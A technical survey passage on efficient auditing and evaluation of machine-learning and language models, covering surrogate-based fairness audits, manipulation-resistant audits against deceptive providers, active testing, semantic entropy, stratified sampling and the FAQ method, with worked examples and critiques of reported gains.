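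1. Train one surrogate to make ΔAUC as large as possible, while keeping its scores within 0.01 of the target's on every input queried so far.
2. Train another to make ΔAUC as small as possible under the same constraint.
3. Take the midpoint of the two values as the estimate and the distance between them as the uncertainty.
4. Query the 16 inputs on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, with extra weight for combinations of group and label that the sample has too few of.

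If both surrogates score a comment 0.9, learning the target's score would probably change little. If one scores it 0.9 and the other 0.2, the target's score must differ from at least one of theirs.

Hartmann and colleagues ran two case studies, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts and 20 repetitions. In the first, they audited HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, using comments about white people and black people from CivilComments. They had trained the model on deliberately falsified labels so that its AUC was about 0.14 lower for comments about black people. The second used Bias-in-Bios, a set of short biographies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored how likely each person was to be a professor, and ΔAUC compared men with women. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below 0.02 or 0.05.

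| Method | CivilComments, 0.02 | CivilComments, 0.05 | Bias-in-Bios, 0.02 | Bias-in-Bios, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| BERT surrogates with stratified sampling | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |

At the stricter target, BAFA used 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and 5 times fewer on Bias-in-Bios. Most of this reduction comes from the surrogates (middle row). On CivilComments, estimating the gap with surrogates cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries actively cut it by a further factor of three. On Bias-in-Bios, the factors were 3.4 and 1.5. The prior likewise contributed more than active choice to Ji and colleagues' estimates of class accuracies.

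### How far the savings hold up

The factor of 41 is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the stratified figure of 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652. Stratified sampling averaged an error of 0.064 after 250 queries and 0.039 after 1,000. If the error had kept shrinking with the square root of the number of queries, it would have reached 0.02 after 2,600 to 3,800 queries, and BAFA's advantage would be 18- to 26-fold.

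Stratified sampling could also have been stronger. Hartmann and colleagues used proportional allocation, which picks few toxic comments if they are rare. But the AUC does not depend on how common toxic comments are, and the auditor already has the labels, so the auditor could query equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. If a tenth of the comments are toxic and the AUC is 0.8, this change, which needs no surrogate, would reduce the number of queries nearly fourfold by a standard approximation.

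CivilComments was also a favourable test for BAFA, because the target and the surrogates were both versions of BERT. GPT-4.1-mini is a harder and more realistic target, but its true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could meet the 0.05 tolerance by always reporting a gap of zero, without making any queries. With 100 queries, BAFA's average error on this task was 0.098, worse than both reporting zero and stratified sampling, which had an error of 0.058. With 250 queries, BAFA's error was 0.022, against 0.043 for stratified sampling. If the true gap is near 0.02, an auditor with an error of 0.022 still can't reliably tell whether the model ranks men or women better. After 1,000 queries, the most accurate method was a simpler one that chose biographies by their text and did not use the two extreme surrogates. Its error was 0.012, and BAFA's was 0.018.

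As with Ji and colleagues' label counts, an auditor can't use these query counts to decide when to stop, because computing them requires the true gap. BAFA has a stopping rule that ends the audit when half the difference between the two surrogates' gaps falls below the tolerance, but Hartmann and colleagues did not use it in the experiments. In one set of tuning runs, the final estimates were off by 0.024 on average, but the surrogates' gaps were still 0.17 apart, so an auditor following the rule would have kept querying.

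The range between the surrogates is guaranteed to contain the true gap only if some version of BERT can match the target's scores on the whole pool and the training finds the real maximum and minimum. The range contained the true gap in 95% of rounds on CivilComments but only 33% on Bias-in-Bios, where it missed by about 0.01 on average, a quarter to a half of the gap itself. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise auditors to treat the range as a working indicator when the surrogate and the target differ in design.

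The training is probably the bigger problem. After 144 queries, nearly all the scores in the pool are still unknown, and BERT can fit those 144 answers while scoring the other texts in many different ways. The true extremes are therefore likely to be much further apart than those found by a short training run. The tuning results fit this explanation. In a variant of BAFA that adds Bayesian optimisation to the choice of queries, the final range was 0.028 wide after 3 training passes per round, 0.058 after 6, 0.009 after 8 and 0.139 after 10. A real version space depends on the target's answers, not on how long the auditor trains. With 8 passes, the average error was 0.022, about five times half the width of the range, so many of these ranges must have missed the true gap.

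BAFA also uses extra computation to save queries. It took 17 to 40 seconds per query on one graphics processor, mostly to train the surrogates. A 340-query audit of GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, would take about 1.6 hours and save about 1,400 calls. This makes sense if the provider limits the number of calls or if each one is expensive, but otherwise the auditor could make the extra calls instead.

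### Providers that answer auditors differently

An audit is of little use if the provider gives the auditor different answers from those it gives its users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

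Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof audits don't prevent this, because they rely on the company answering honestly. They only limit what the company can do after the audit without contradicting its answers.

A provider can fake a fairness result with very few false answers. Changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by 1 divided by the group's size. To reduce the measured gap from d to a permitted ε, the provider must therefore change at least (d − ε) × n decisions, where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that two false answers are enough to hide a gap of 0.01 when each group has 200 people.

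An auditor can better detect manipulation by knowing roughly what honest answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the auditor a set of models that would be plausible for the task, and treats answers that none of them would give as a sign of manipulation. This works only if the provider doesn't know which set the auditor is using. Access to the model's internal layers can also help. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Access to the layers was decisive for detecting this, although it had mattered little for measuring the gap.

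Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the queries instead. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The provider labels all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then looks up the answers for a random subset by *private information retrieval*. For each lookup, the auditor sends an encrypted request, the provider combines the still-encrypted request with its whole table of answers, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the answer. The provider never learns which inputs the auditor chose, so to manipulate the audit, it would have to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. A lookup takes milliseconds for tables of up to about 100 megabytes.

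To catch false answers, the auditor also includes some check queries whose true answers it already knows, for example from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider falsifies a share f of its answers and each of k checks has a probability q of going unrecognised, the auditor detects the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ.

Godinot and colleagues applied this to a provider that wants to hide half of its model's unfairness, with q at 0.8. For a model trained on criminal records, with a gap of 0.164 between racial groups, the provider gave 39 false answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in a hidden one. The chance of detection with 50 checks rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate speech classifier whose smaller group made up 8% of the data, the chance of detection rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still too low to deter a provider.

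These figures probably overstate the benefit. The 156 false answers would remove the gap from the candidate set entirely, but by a normal approximation the provider needs only about 94 to have the 80% chance of passing that Godinot and colleagues assume. The 50 checks would then detect them 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 68% of an ordinary audit. The chance of detection depends on the share of false answers, not their number, so enlarging the candidate set does little unless the auditor also adds checks.

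Active selection can make an audit easier to manipulate, because a provider that knows the method may be able to predict the queries. In the lending example, the first query is always a score of 50. Private retrieval would hide even these choices, and in principle an auditor could use it to select inputs adaptively. But the guarantees of Godinot and colleagues cover only subsets drawn uniformly at random, partly because a provider could object that the auditor hand-picked the subset to make the provider look unfair.

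## Active testing of language models: from one-token answers to generated text

Kossen and colleagues developed active testing on classifiers small enough that an evaluator could train several surrogates and run the target on every input. With a language model of 70 billion parameters, those two steps can cost more than the labels they save. Language models also usually answer in free text, so there is no fixed list of labels for computing an expected loss. Researchers first reduced the computation needed for tasks with one-word answers, then turned to generated text.

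### Treating the model as a classifier

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada and colleagues use these probabilities to turn the model into a classifier. For example, the evaluator asks the model whether a film review is positive or negative, takes the probabilities of the tokens "positive" and "negative", and rescales them to add up to one. If a label is longer than one token, the evaluator uses its main part. Llama 2 splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive", so the evaluator uses "subject".

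The quantity to estimate is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct label. If f(y) is the target's probability for label y and π(y) is the surrogate's, the expected loss is

−[π(y₁) log f(y₁) + π(y₂) log f(y₂) + …],

which is called the *cross-entropy*. Suppose the surrogate gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. If the target does too, the expected loss is 0.33. If the target gives "positive" only 0.1, the expected loss is 2.08, and the evaluator is about six times as likely to pick that review.

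### A surrogate made from a prompt

Berrada and colleagues use *in-context learning* instead of training a surrogate. They put 50 labelled examples, or five for longer questions, in the prompt of an existing language model and ask it to label the next input. Neither the model's parameters nor the examples change during the evaluation, so the surrogate needs only one pass over the pool.

The surrogate does not need refitting, because under LURE an outdated surrogate only makes the estimate less precise. Active Surrogate Estimators depend much more on the surrogate. With the fixed surrogate, they did well with a 70-billion-parameter target model on hate speech, but did clearly worse than LURE in the other settings.

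The cross-entropy still requires the target's output on the whole pool. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the target's probabilities with the surrogate's. The score becomes the surrogate's *entropy*, −[π(y₁) log π(y₁) + π(y₂) log π(y₂) + …], which measures how uncertain its prediction is. With two labels, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9. The evaluator now runs the target only on the chosen inputs, so the method saves queries as well as labels. When Berrada and colleagues tried this with a surrogate a tenth the size of the target, the selection still worked well. The more recent *CELEUS* (2026) notes that rules based only on a surrogate could avoid running the target on the whole pool, but the version it tests still runs the target on every input.

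The same approach works when the evaluator already has all the labels and wants to make fewer queries. The evaluator can then use the surrogate's actual loss on each input instead of its expected loss. This beat uniform sampling on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

### When a small surrogate is good enough

Berrada and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters (7B and 70B) on classifying film reviews, financial news, hate speech, and subjective versus objective sentences. With up to 400 labels, active testing typically had 32% lower squared error than uniform sampling, which corresponds to needing about a third fewer labels for the same error. They also ran tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and with Gemma 3, a 4B model from another developer, as both surrogate and target.

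The gain depends heavily on which model is being measured and which is used to measure it. The table shows the median squared error with 100 labels, as a percentage of the error with uniform sampling. All the models had labelled examples in their prompts.

| Dataset | 7B target, 7B surrogate | 7B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, 7B surrogate | 70B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, Gemma surrogate |
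|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 63% | 30% | 62% | 49% | 51% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 68% | 87% | 178% | 100% |
| Subjectivity | 67% | 28% | 125% | 76% | 102% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 64% | 114% | 95% | 88% |
| MMLU | 86% | 43% | 123% | 110% | 83% |

A large surrogate always helped to measure the small target, but when the target was large, the small Llama surrogate gave a worse estimate than uniform sampling on three of five datasets. The small surrogate was more useful when the 70B target had no examples in its prompt, reducing the estimate's error by 26% to 51% on the four shorter tasks. But without examples, that target was right on only 26% of the financial news sentences and 55% of the subjectivity sentences, and guessing would get half of the latter right. The largest reduction at 100 labels, 79%, was for this target on the subjectivity task. Evaluators usually need to measure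 more accurate models, for which the benefit is smaller.

For the subjectivity task, the 7B surrogate's expected losses were almost uncorrelated with the 70B target's actual losses (−0.03), so the surrogate gave no useful guidance. On MMLU, Gemma was a better surrogate for the 70B model than the 70B model itself, although it answered fewer questions correctly (58% against 65%). This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that a surrogate helps more if it makes different mistakes from the target. But making different mistakes isn't enough, since a 1B version of Gemma that scored at chance on MMLU (25% on four-option questions) did no better than uniform sampling.

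All these results are for log loss, so they do not show how many labels the method would save when measuring accuracy, which most benchmarks use.

### Wrong labels and the error of a single run

The worst result in the table is for film reviews, with the 70B model as its own surrogate. With 400 labels, the squared error was more than three times that of uniform sampling. Berrada and colleagues traced this to 136 of the pool's 10,000 sentences, on which the target had a log loss above 3. About two thirds of them had the wrong label. The model classified these mislabeled sentences confidently and correctly, so the selection rule rarely picked them, but the wrong labels gave them very large losses.

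Together, the 136 sentences contribute at least 0.05 to an average loss of 0.18. The method gives every input at least a tenth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. If all 136 were at that minimum, 400 draws would include an average of about 0.5 of them, so most evaluations would miss them all and underestimate the loss. Removing the sentences solved the problem, but an evaluator who doesn't have the labels yet can't remove them in advance. The problem did not occur with the smaller surrogate.

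An evaluator normally runs an evaluation once and needs to know how far off the result may be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this error with the *bootstrap*. They draw a random sample, with replacement, from the run's weighted losses, keeping the sample size the same, and average it. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages to estimate the method's mean squared error. They also calculate a 95% interval for the mean squared error, which contained the true value about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels.

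The bootstrap ignores the dependence between draws, and it can resample only losses the evaluator has already seen. In the film-review example, if a run missed all the mislabelled sentences, the bootstrap would give a small error even though the run's estimate was far too low.

### Entropy over words and over meanings

A model that writes whole answers doesn't choose from a short list of labels, but one can still compute an entropy from the probabilities of its possible answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show why this entropy is misleading. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome", although the model would then be much less sure of the capital.

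Their solution is *semantic entropy*, which adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy:

−[p(c₁) log p(c₁) + p(c₂) log p(c₂) + …],

where p(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. The two versions of "Paris" now count as one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. To find the meanings, Kuhn and colleagues draw several answers from the model and use a smaller language model to check whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. If both do, they go in the same group. In a manual check of 300 answers, these judgements were right 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

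Many commercial models do not output their probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore also estimate p(c) as the fraction of sampled answers with meaning c. If seven of ten answers are "Paris", two are "Lyon" and one is "Marseille", the semantic entropy is 0.80.

A related measure of certainty is *self-consistency*, the share of a model's repeated runs on a problem that give the most common final answer (0.7 in the example). The term comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which has a model reason through a problem several times and keeps the most common answer.

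Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict which answers were wrong. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. Semantic entropy detects answers that vary from run to run. But a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times. Semantic entropy is then zero, so an evaluator who samples in proportion to it would almost never check that question.

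### Why better entropy does not rescue the weights

When Liu and colleagues extended LURE to generated text, they first chose inputs by a surrogate's token entropy, averaged over the whole answer. With 100 labels, this did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Besides the problem with paraphrases, token entropy barely distinguishes between inputs, because modern models are so confident that nearly all the values fall in a narrow range near zero.

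Semantic entropy accounts for paraphrases, but it did not beat uniform sampling on any benchmark either, because LURE's weights still magnified the disagreements between surrogate and target. Measuring the surrogate's uncertainty better does not fix this if the target is uncertain about different questions.

### Strata in place of weights

Liu and colleagues replace LURE with stratified sampling, in four steps:

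1. Run the surrogate ten times on every input, and compute its semantic entropy and self-consistency.
2. Put all inputs with zero semantic entropy in one stratum, and divide the rest by semantic entropy into four strata of equal size.
3. Divide the labels among the strata by an approximate Neyman allocation.
4. Choose inputs uniformly at random within each stratum, run and score the target on them, and average the strata's results in proportion to their size.

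To approximate the unknown standard deviations that Neyman allocation needs, Liu and colleagues use the surrogate's average self-consistency in stratum h, written pₕ, as a stand-in for the target's accuracy there. The number of labels is proportional to

Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75),

where Nₕ is the number of inputs in the stratum.

As with any stratified sample, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the surrogate is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) forms strata from the confidence a model reports in its own answers, and for the same reason its estimate stays unbiased even if the reported confidence is badly inflated.

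The constant 0.75 keeps sampling rates much closer to uniform than Neyman allocation does. A standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the factor in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The sampling rate in one stratum is therefore at most 1.67 times the rate in another, and an input's weight is at most 1.67 times what it would be under uniform sampling. In a sample of 100, one unexpected error adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the estimated error rate. With LURE and the minimum selection probability that Berrada and colleagues use, one such error could add about 10 percentage points.

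The 80/20 example shows the drawback of this caution and what it protects against. The table gives the standard error with 100 labels when the surrogate correctly identifies the hard group and when it swaps the two groups.

| Allocation | Hard-group labels, surrogate right | Standard error | Hard-group labels, surrogate wrong | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 2.4 points | 20 | 2.4 points |
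| With the constant 0.75 | 27 | 2.1 points | 15 | 2.7 points |
| Neyman | 56 | 1.8 points | 5 | 4.5 points |

Uniform sampling has a standard error of 3.1 points. With the added constant, the method has a lower standard error even when the surrogate misidentifies the hard group, because the strata still separate the two groups.

### How much the strata and the allocation each save

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions and on MMBench, a set of questions about images. In each case the surrogate was a smaller model from the same family as the target. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The next table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same mean squared error.

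| Benchmark | Pool | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. Since the evaluator runs the target only on the chosen inputs, the method saves the same share of queries.

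About half of the gain comes from the strata alone. On MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and the 9B target, the mean squared error under proportional allocation was 91.4% of the error under uniform sampling, averaged over five budgets. Approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%. True Neyman allocation, which requires all the labels, reached 82.8%, so the surrogate's self-consistency seems good enough for deciding how many labels to give each stratum.

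Simulation noise makes these comparisons less precise than they look. With 100 labels, the approximate allocation scored 80.7%, better than the true one's 85.7%, although no allocation can beat the true one with the same strata, apart from small rounding effects. The noise must therefore be several points at a single budget, even with 3,000 repetitions. The tests of the added constant also suggest noise. Setting it to 5 makes the sampling rates of any two strata differ by at most 10%, which is almost proportional allocation, yet the average was 87.6% instead of 91.4%. Liu and colleagues chose five strata over three or eight based on differences of about two points in this kind of average, so the best number of strata is uncertain.

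Optimal allocation helped even less in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), which estimated how a teaching programme affected students' writing without having people grade every essay. The researchers divided the essays into four strata using a language model's scores and had people grade 1,588 of them, 30% of the total. The estimated effect had a standard error of 0.043 with proportional allocation and 0.042 with optimal allocation.

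Saving labels also requires many surrogate runs. On GPQA-Diamond, ten runs on each of 198 questions make 1,980 runs to save 8 labels, or about 250 runs per label saved. The figure is about 540 on MMLU-Redux, 1,600 on MMLU-Pro and 3,600 on MMBench. This is worthwhile if an expert has to grade each answer and the surrogate is a small model. If a program grades the answers, the only saving is in queries to the target, and a surrogate from the same family would have to be hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run than the target. An evaluator who tests many targets on the same pool can reuse the surrogate's answers.

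### Turning questions into true/false statements

Other researchers have tried to keep LURE by changing the task. Multiple-choice options differ from one question to the next, which makes it hard to compare a model's uncertainty across questions. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) turns every question into a true-or-false statement. Suppose a model, asked which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, gives vitamin C a probability of 0.8 and vitamin D 0.15. The method takes the second choice and has GPT-4o write a statement such as "Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin D". The target then judges whether the statement is true.

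They tried several selection rules with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Choosing statements by the target's entropy gave 4.5 times the squared error of uniform sampling on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The best rule overall scored each statement by

−½ log p(true) − ½ log p(false),

and reduced the error by 53% on PubMedQA and by about a third on two other datasets, for an average reduction of 40%.

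Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe this rule as giving less weight to statements on which the model is deceptively confident, but their formula gives confident answers higher scores. The score is 0.69 when the model is undecided and 2.31 when it gives one answer a probability of 0.99. Confident answers are therefore more likely to be selected, which may be why the rule works. A confident answer that is wrong has a small weight under this rule, but would have a very large one under the entropy rule.

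The size of the gain is uncertain. Each result is an average of squared errors over only ten runs, and such an average typically varies by about 45% from one set of ten runs to the next. The 40% gain is also for the best of nine rules compared on the same data. The estimates appear to describe the target's performance on the true/false statements, and its accuracy on those differed by 3 to 6 points from its accuracy on the original questions.

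### Using the target's hidden states

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups inputs by the target's *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. It runs the target on every input, records the state of a middle layer just before the first word of the answer, and uses these states to divide the inputs into clusters of equal size. The idea is that a model tends to do equally well on questions it processes in similar ways.

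The next label goes to the cluster with the highest value of

(w/T) × (σ + 2β/√T),

where w is the cluster's size, T the number of labels it already has and σ the standard deviation of their scores. The last term allows for the possibility that the true standard deviation is higher than the observed one. Huang and colleagues set β to about 4.6 for a budget of 100 labels. A cluster with ten labels then has a last term of 2.9, while σ can't exceed 0.5 for right-or-wrong scores. The rule therefore divides the labels almost equally among the clusters, which is close to proportional allocation because the clusters are the same size. This may explain why adaptive allocation contributed less than the other parts of the method when they removed each part in turn.

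Within a cluster, AcTracer picks the input that brings the target model's confidence on the chosen inputs closest to its confidence on the whole cluster. Liu and colleagues point out that the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because this choice is not random. The method also requires a query for every input in the pool and access to the target model's internals, which commercial providers do not offer.

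Huang and colleagues tested five models on trivia, mathematics, exam questions, truthfulness and programming. AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. They compared it with five other selection methods but not with uniform sampling, so the results don't show how many labels it saves over the simplest alternative.

### Answers that a program can read

Nearly all of these methods have been tested on answers that a program can reduce to a standard form, such as a number or the letter of an option. Liu and colleagues let their models reason at length, then use a parser to extract the final answer. The parser failed on fewer than 1% of outputs. Two outputs count as having the same meaning if their extracted answers match, so no language model has to compare them. AcTracer's programming tasks are a partial exception because two very different programs can both be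 correct, so tests that run the code determine whether each program is correct.

Longer answers are harder to group by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give an example in which some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. Their method counted these as different meanings and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. A biography contains many claims, and repeated versions may agree only in part and order the claims differently. For biographies, they had a language model split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer, then measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

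With stratified sampling, mistakes in this grouping would make the estimate less precise but not biased. Mistakes in scoring the target's own answers are more serious, because a wrong score enters the estimate directly, however well the evaluator chose the input. Liu and colleagues therefore used only questions with verifiable answers, so that grading errors would not obscure the sampling method's error.

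## Factorized Active Querying: using earlier models' results to choose questions and bound the error

Liu and colleagues ran a surrogate ten times on every question to find out which questions were hard. On an established benchmark, many earlier models have already answered the same questions, and their results contain much of that information. Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), a method by Wu and colleagues, uses these results to predict a new model's answers, chooses questions based on the predictions, and reports a confidence interval for the model's accuracy. Most other methods that reuse old results give only an estimated score, with no guarantee about its error.

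### Predicting a new model's answers

The record is a table with one row for each earlier model and one column for each question. An entry is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and blank if nobody ran that model on that question. FAQ describes each model i by a short list of numbers uᵢ, and each question j by a list vⱼ of the same length. The predicted chance that the model answers the question correctly is

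σ(uᵢ · vⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. Statisticians call this kind of model a *factor model*. A computer finds the lists that best fit the filled entries of the table. One entry in the lists might turn out large for questions that need mathematics and for models that are good at it, although nobody assigns these meanings in advance.

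For a new model, the evaluator keeps the question lists fixed and learns only the model's own list. Its starting guess for that list is a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the earlier models' lists, which it updates after each answer.

### One round with four questions

Suppose the pool has only four questions. To keep the arithmetic short, we describe each model by a single number, its skill, which has mean 0 and variance 1 among the earlier models. The predicted chance of a right answer is σ(a + b × skill), where a measures how easy the question is and b measures how strongly the chance depends on skill.

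| Question | a | b | Predicted chance | Selection probability | Result (unknown until queried) | Estimate if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 | right | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 | right | 0.86 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | wrong | 0.16 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 | right | 1.30 |

The predictions average 0.595, while the true accuracy is 0.75. The evaluator draws question D, and the model unexpectedly gets it right. The estimate from this round is the average prediction plus the weighted prediction error:

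φ = 0.595 + (1 − 0.269)/(4 × 0.259) = 1.30.

A single round can give an impossible value like this one. The final estimate is the average of φ over all rounds.

The evaluator then updates the model's skill. With p as the predicted chance for question D, the new variance is

1/(1 + p(1 − p)b²) = 1/(1 + 0.197 × 4) = 0.56,

and the new mean is 0.56 × 2 × (1 − 0.269) = 0.82. The predictions for the four questions rise to 0.94, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.65. The next round starts from these.

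### Why wrong predictions do not bias the estimate

The average of the table's last column, weighted by the selection probabilities, is 0.75, which is the true accuracy even though the predictions were too low. It would equal the true accuracy with any predictions, because φ is an importance-weighted control variate and its expected correction is the average prediction error over the whole pool.

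This holds in every round, whatever happened before, provided that the evaluator sets the predictions and probabilities before seeing the answer.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on each side of the estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches 95% as the budget grows, if the variance stabilizes and no single weight dominates. The proof doesn't require the factor model to be right, but it does require drawing questions with replacement. When they removed questions already asked and kept the same formula, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, because the formula no longer used the actual selection probabilities.

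### Choosing the questions

The selection probabilities affect the variance of a round only through the sum over the pool of

(zⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²/(N² qⱼ).

Here zⱼ is the result on question j, p̂ⱼ is its predicted chance of success and qⱼ is its selection probability. If the model has a chance pⱼ of answering question j correctly and the prediction equals pⱼ, the expected squared error is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The sum is then smallest when qⱼ is proportional to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)). This is Neyman allocation with every question as its own group. In the 80/20 example, correct predictions would give a standard error of 1.8 points with 100 queries, the same as Neyman allocation.

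Early in an evaluation, though, the evaluator knows little about the new model, so the predictions are unreliable. FAQ also gives each question an exploration score, which approximates how much the model's answer would reduce the uncertainty about its overall accuracy. In the four-question example, selecting by this score would give C and D, the questions that depend most on skill, a combined probability of 78%, compared with 55% under the square-root rule.

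FAQ starts with the exploration score and shifts to the square-root rule over the first part of the budget. It also raises the mixed probabilities to a power that increases from near 0, where all questions are almost equally likely, to at most 1. Finally, it mixes in uniform sampling, 5% by default, which limits any answer's weight to 20. With 239 queries, the smallest budget in the experiments, one badly predicted answer can still move the estimate by up to 8.4 points.

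### Choosing from a pool or from a stream

FAQ builds on active inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024. In the sequential version that Wu and colleagues compare with FAQ, questions arrive in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator chooses a probability πₜ and queries the model with that probability. Every question contributes its prediction to the estimate, and a queried question also contributes its prediction error divided by πₜ. This estimate is also unbiased, but the evaluator can't bring an informative question forward, and the number of queries matches the budget only on average.

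Active inference was also tested with the same factor model, to show how much FAQ's freedom to choose questions matters. FAQ's intervals were clearly narrower when the budget was below about 10% of the pool, but active inference's were narrower by similar margins at larger budgets. One likely reason is that active inference never asks the same question twice. When the number of draws equals a quarter of the pool, about 12% of them are repeats even under uniform sampling with replacement, and FAQ's unequal probabilities produce more. FAQ also kept concentrating its draws on certain questions after there was little left to learn about the model, which produced large weights with little benefit.

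### Tests on 2,200 later models

Wu and colleagues collected the results of about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They made one pool from MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and another from the 9,574 questions in five smaller benchmarks. The older half of the models supplied the past results, and the newer half served as test models. They simulated 100 evaluations of each test model at each of ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of the pool.

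With complete past results, FAQ's effective sample size was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best baseline. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 FAQ queries gave an interval as narrow as 7,515 uniformly sampled queries did. The baselines used each question's average past result to set selection probabilities, predict the new result, or both. Wu and colleagues picked the best version after seeing the test results, which favours the baselines. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and did not vary systematically with a model's accuracy or release date.

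The comparison with uniform sampling probably overstates the saving. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling assumes that each question enters the sample independently and that the evaluator divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions instead of the actual number. For a small sample from a large pool, this estimate has a variance of about θ/n, where θ is the accuracy, while the plain average of n random questions has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that the earlier models averaged 26% accuracy on 500 of the MMLU-Pro questions. At that accuracy, a fivefold gain over this estimate would be a 3.7-fold gain over a plain average. For a model with 90% accuracy, the first variance is ten times the second. Baselines that subtract a prediction from each result largely avoid this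 problem, so the 1.8- to 2.4-fold gain over them is the safer figure.

The saving also depends on how well earlier models' results predict the new model's results. Wu and colleagues sorted the test models by the share of their results that the factor model predicted correctly before the first query. With a budget of 7.5% of the five-benchmark pool, the gain over uniform sampling was 5.43-fold for the best-predicted quarter of models (80% correct) and 2.64-fold for the worst-predicted quarter (66%). They also degraded the earlier models' results in several ways, and the table shows the gain over uniform sampling on the same pool in each case.

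| Change to the past results | Budget 2.5% | Budget 7.5% | Budget 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest half of the earlier models removed | 3.32 | 3.59 | 3.58 |
| 5% of results flipped at random | 3.85 | 4.30 | 4.36 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ models removed, then used as test models | 2.54 | 3.31 | 3.57 |

However, FAQ needs some earlier models' results on the benchmark itself. When only 0.1% of the table was filled, its advantage over the best baseline was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. In another test, Wu and colleagues evaluated models on GPQA without fitting the factor model to any GPQA results. Instead, they gave each GPQA question the average list of the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. The gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32-fold. Even this test used some GPQA results, because they tuned the selection settings on 443 other models, which they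 assumed the evaluator could query.

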